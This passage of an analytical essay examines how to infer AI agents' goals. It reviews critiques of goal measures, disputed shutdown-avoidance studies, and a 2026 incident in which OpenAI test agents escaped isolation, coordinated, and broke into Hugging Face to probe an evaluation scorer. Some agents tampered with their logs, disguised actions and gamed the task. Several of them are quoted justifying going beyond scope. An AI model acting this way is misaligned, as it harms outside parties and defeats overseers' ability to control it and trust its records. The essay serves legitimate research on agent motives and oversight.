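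An agent may also fail because it lacks the ability. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring an agent's abilities separately, then comparing its performance with the best that an agent with those abilities could do. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could handle several of their examples.

A harder objection is that goals don't come with exact descriptions. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would cream cheese do? Does it want to eat now, or to have the cheese for later? Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one can always add another condition to a goal, and that it is generally very hard to tell an agent whose goal includes the extra condition from one whose goal doesn't.

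Other agents make the calculation even harder. When two mice want the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not expect looking inside the agent to settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to identify the task from a network's weights. The probe did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks do not directly encode goals, since very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because a network's weights determine everything it does. Running each network on both tasks would show which one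 it had learned, unless training on one task also taught the other. The weights therefore probably contained the information, and the probe failed to find it. The Sokoban agent is a counterexample to any general claim that networks do not encode what they are about to do.

A better argument is that goals lie partly outside the agent. A mouse may learn to look for something yellow and so find cheese. Its inner state represents yellow things, and its search counts as a search for cheese only because of what is in the maze. But an experimenter could test which of the two the mouse is looking for by putting a yellow block in the maze and seeing where it goes.

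Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between an agent and the framework used to model it. That is right, but it does not make the score subjective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, yet everyone who measures it against the road gets the same answer. Two observers who agree on the goal, the mazes and the available acts will likewise calculate the same score for a mouse. If they disagree about which goal to test, they can look for a maze in which the best move differs between the two goals. If no such maze is possible, it is doubtful that they disagree about anything in the mouse.

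In practice, researchers can never run all the tests, so any description of an agent's goal will remain vague about cases nobody has tried. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are, though they acknowledge that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations did not include. Another response to the limits of behavioural tests is to decode what the agent represents, as Arghal and colleagues did.

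### Motives in AI incidents

People often want to know an artificial agent's goal because it has done something alarming. Much of the evidence is then a few striking transcripts, which may be as unrepresentative as the letters Romanes received. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised the problem of relying on anecdotes in research on AI scheming, which means a system secretly pursuing its own goals.

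Researchers also disagreed in 2025 about why some language models had avoided being shut down. Some thought the models were protecting themselves, and others thought their instructions were ambiguous. A model that has work to finish and an instruction to allow a shutdown may have to choose between them, and it may wrongly put the work first. Staying on helps a model both to protect itself and to finish its work, just as walking to the tree helps an agent to reach both food and shade.

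A clearer instruction could separate the two explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researchers tell the model plainly that allowing the shutdown comes first, and that a model that had misunderstood would then avoid the shutdown 5 per cent of the time, while one that protects itself would avoid it 60 per cent of the time. If the model still avoids the shutdown, the ratio in favour of self-protection is 0.6/0.05 = 12. If it complies, the ratio is 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, which is only modest evidence against self-protection. The researchers could also let the model finish its work before they shut it down. The model would then have no unfinished task to protect, but as much reason as before to protect itself.

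The most detailed evidence about motive comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

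The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. This was impossible, by mistake, for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

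The agents' behaviour alone could easily mislead an observer about what they wanted. Within hours of making contact, they had found another way to produce the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who didn't know what the agents believed might reason that an agent that wanted a good score would have handed in its flag, so these agents must have wanted something else, such as other people's data. An inverse planner that assumed the agents knew the facts, as Baker and colleagues assumed of their aliens, would probably get the goal wrong.

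METR concluded that the attack seemed intended mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Its investigators had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack, during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason the agent appeared to have | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
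| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the model classified about 60 per cent of agents as seeking the scorer and about 30 per cent as seeking solutions or records. METR warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records in order to learn about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

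GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the classifying, was also behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled METR. The counts are therefore better evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread than of the exact proportions.

The agents' actions give this reading some support. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. It assigned other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest. However, the transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time.

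Some agents also appeared to want to help the others. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the group information. This is weaker evidence of altruism than it looks, because many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, leaving them little to lose. One that still had a large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher also noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

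One of the investigators discussed the case on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where a reader suggested in a comment that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator would then be means to that end. This fits much of the evidence, but "the task" needs a more exact description. The instructions required agents to use the specified weakness, and METR found that they often acknowledged that their approach was not intended. They were pursuing a passing score more than the task as the instructions described it. The reader's explanation also fits less well with the agents that helped others to their own detriment, or that had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting.

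### What written reasoning adds

The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer would have been very hard to discover without their written reasoning. When several ends would lead to the same act, the reasoning also shows which of them an agent was considering. And because an agent writes this reasoning before acting, it can't be an excuse made up after the result is known.

It also shows how some agents dealt with their objections. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is good evidence that the agent understood what was allowed. It is weaker evidence of why the agent continued, because the quotation gives two reasons and the agent might have continued without either.

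A model may give a plausible reason that has little to do with what makes it act, as models have done when researchers biased them towards a wrong answer. Suppose an agent that joins to learn about the scorer says so with probability 0.95, and an agent that joins only because the others have gives the same reason half the time. The first agent is only 1.9 times as likely as the second to give that reason, so the statement is weak evidence that an agent joined to learn about the scorer. A thousand such statements may add little if all the agents come from the same model and share a tendency to give that reason.

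An agent might also write its reasoning to mislead whoever reads it. At least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised, though METR found only small tests. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, and one wondered whether its thoughts were recorded. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always said they were tampering to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This frankness makes their reasoning more credible, although successful concealment would be hard to find.

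Researchers can test whether a stated reason affects an agent's behaviour by changing the circumstance the reason refers to and running the agent again. For example, they could tell agents in the same position that nobody will check how they obtained the flag. An agent that wants a passing score should then hand in its flag and stop, while one that wants access to other systems should carry on. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
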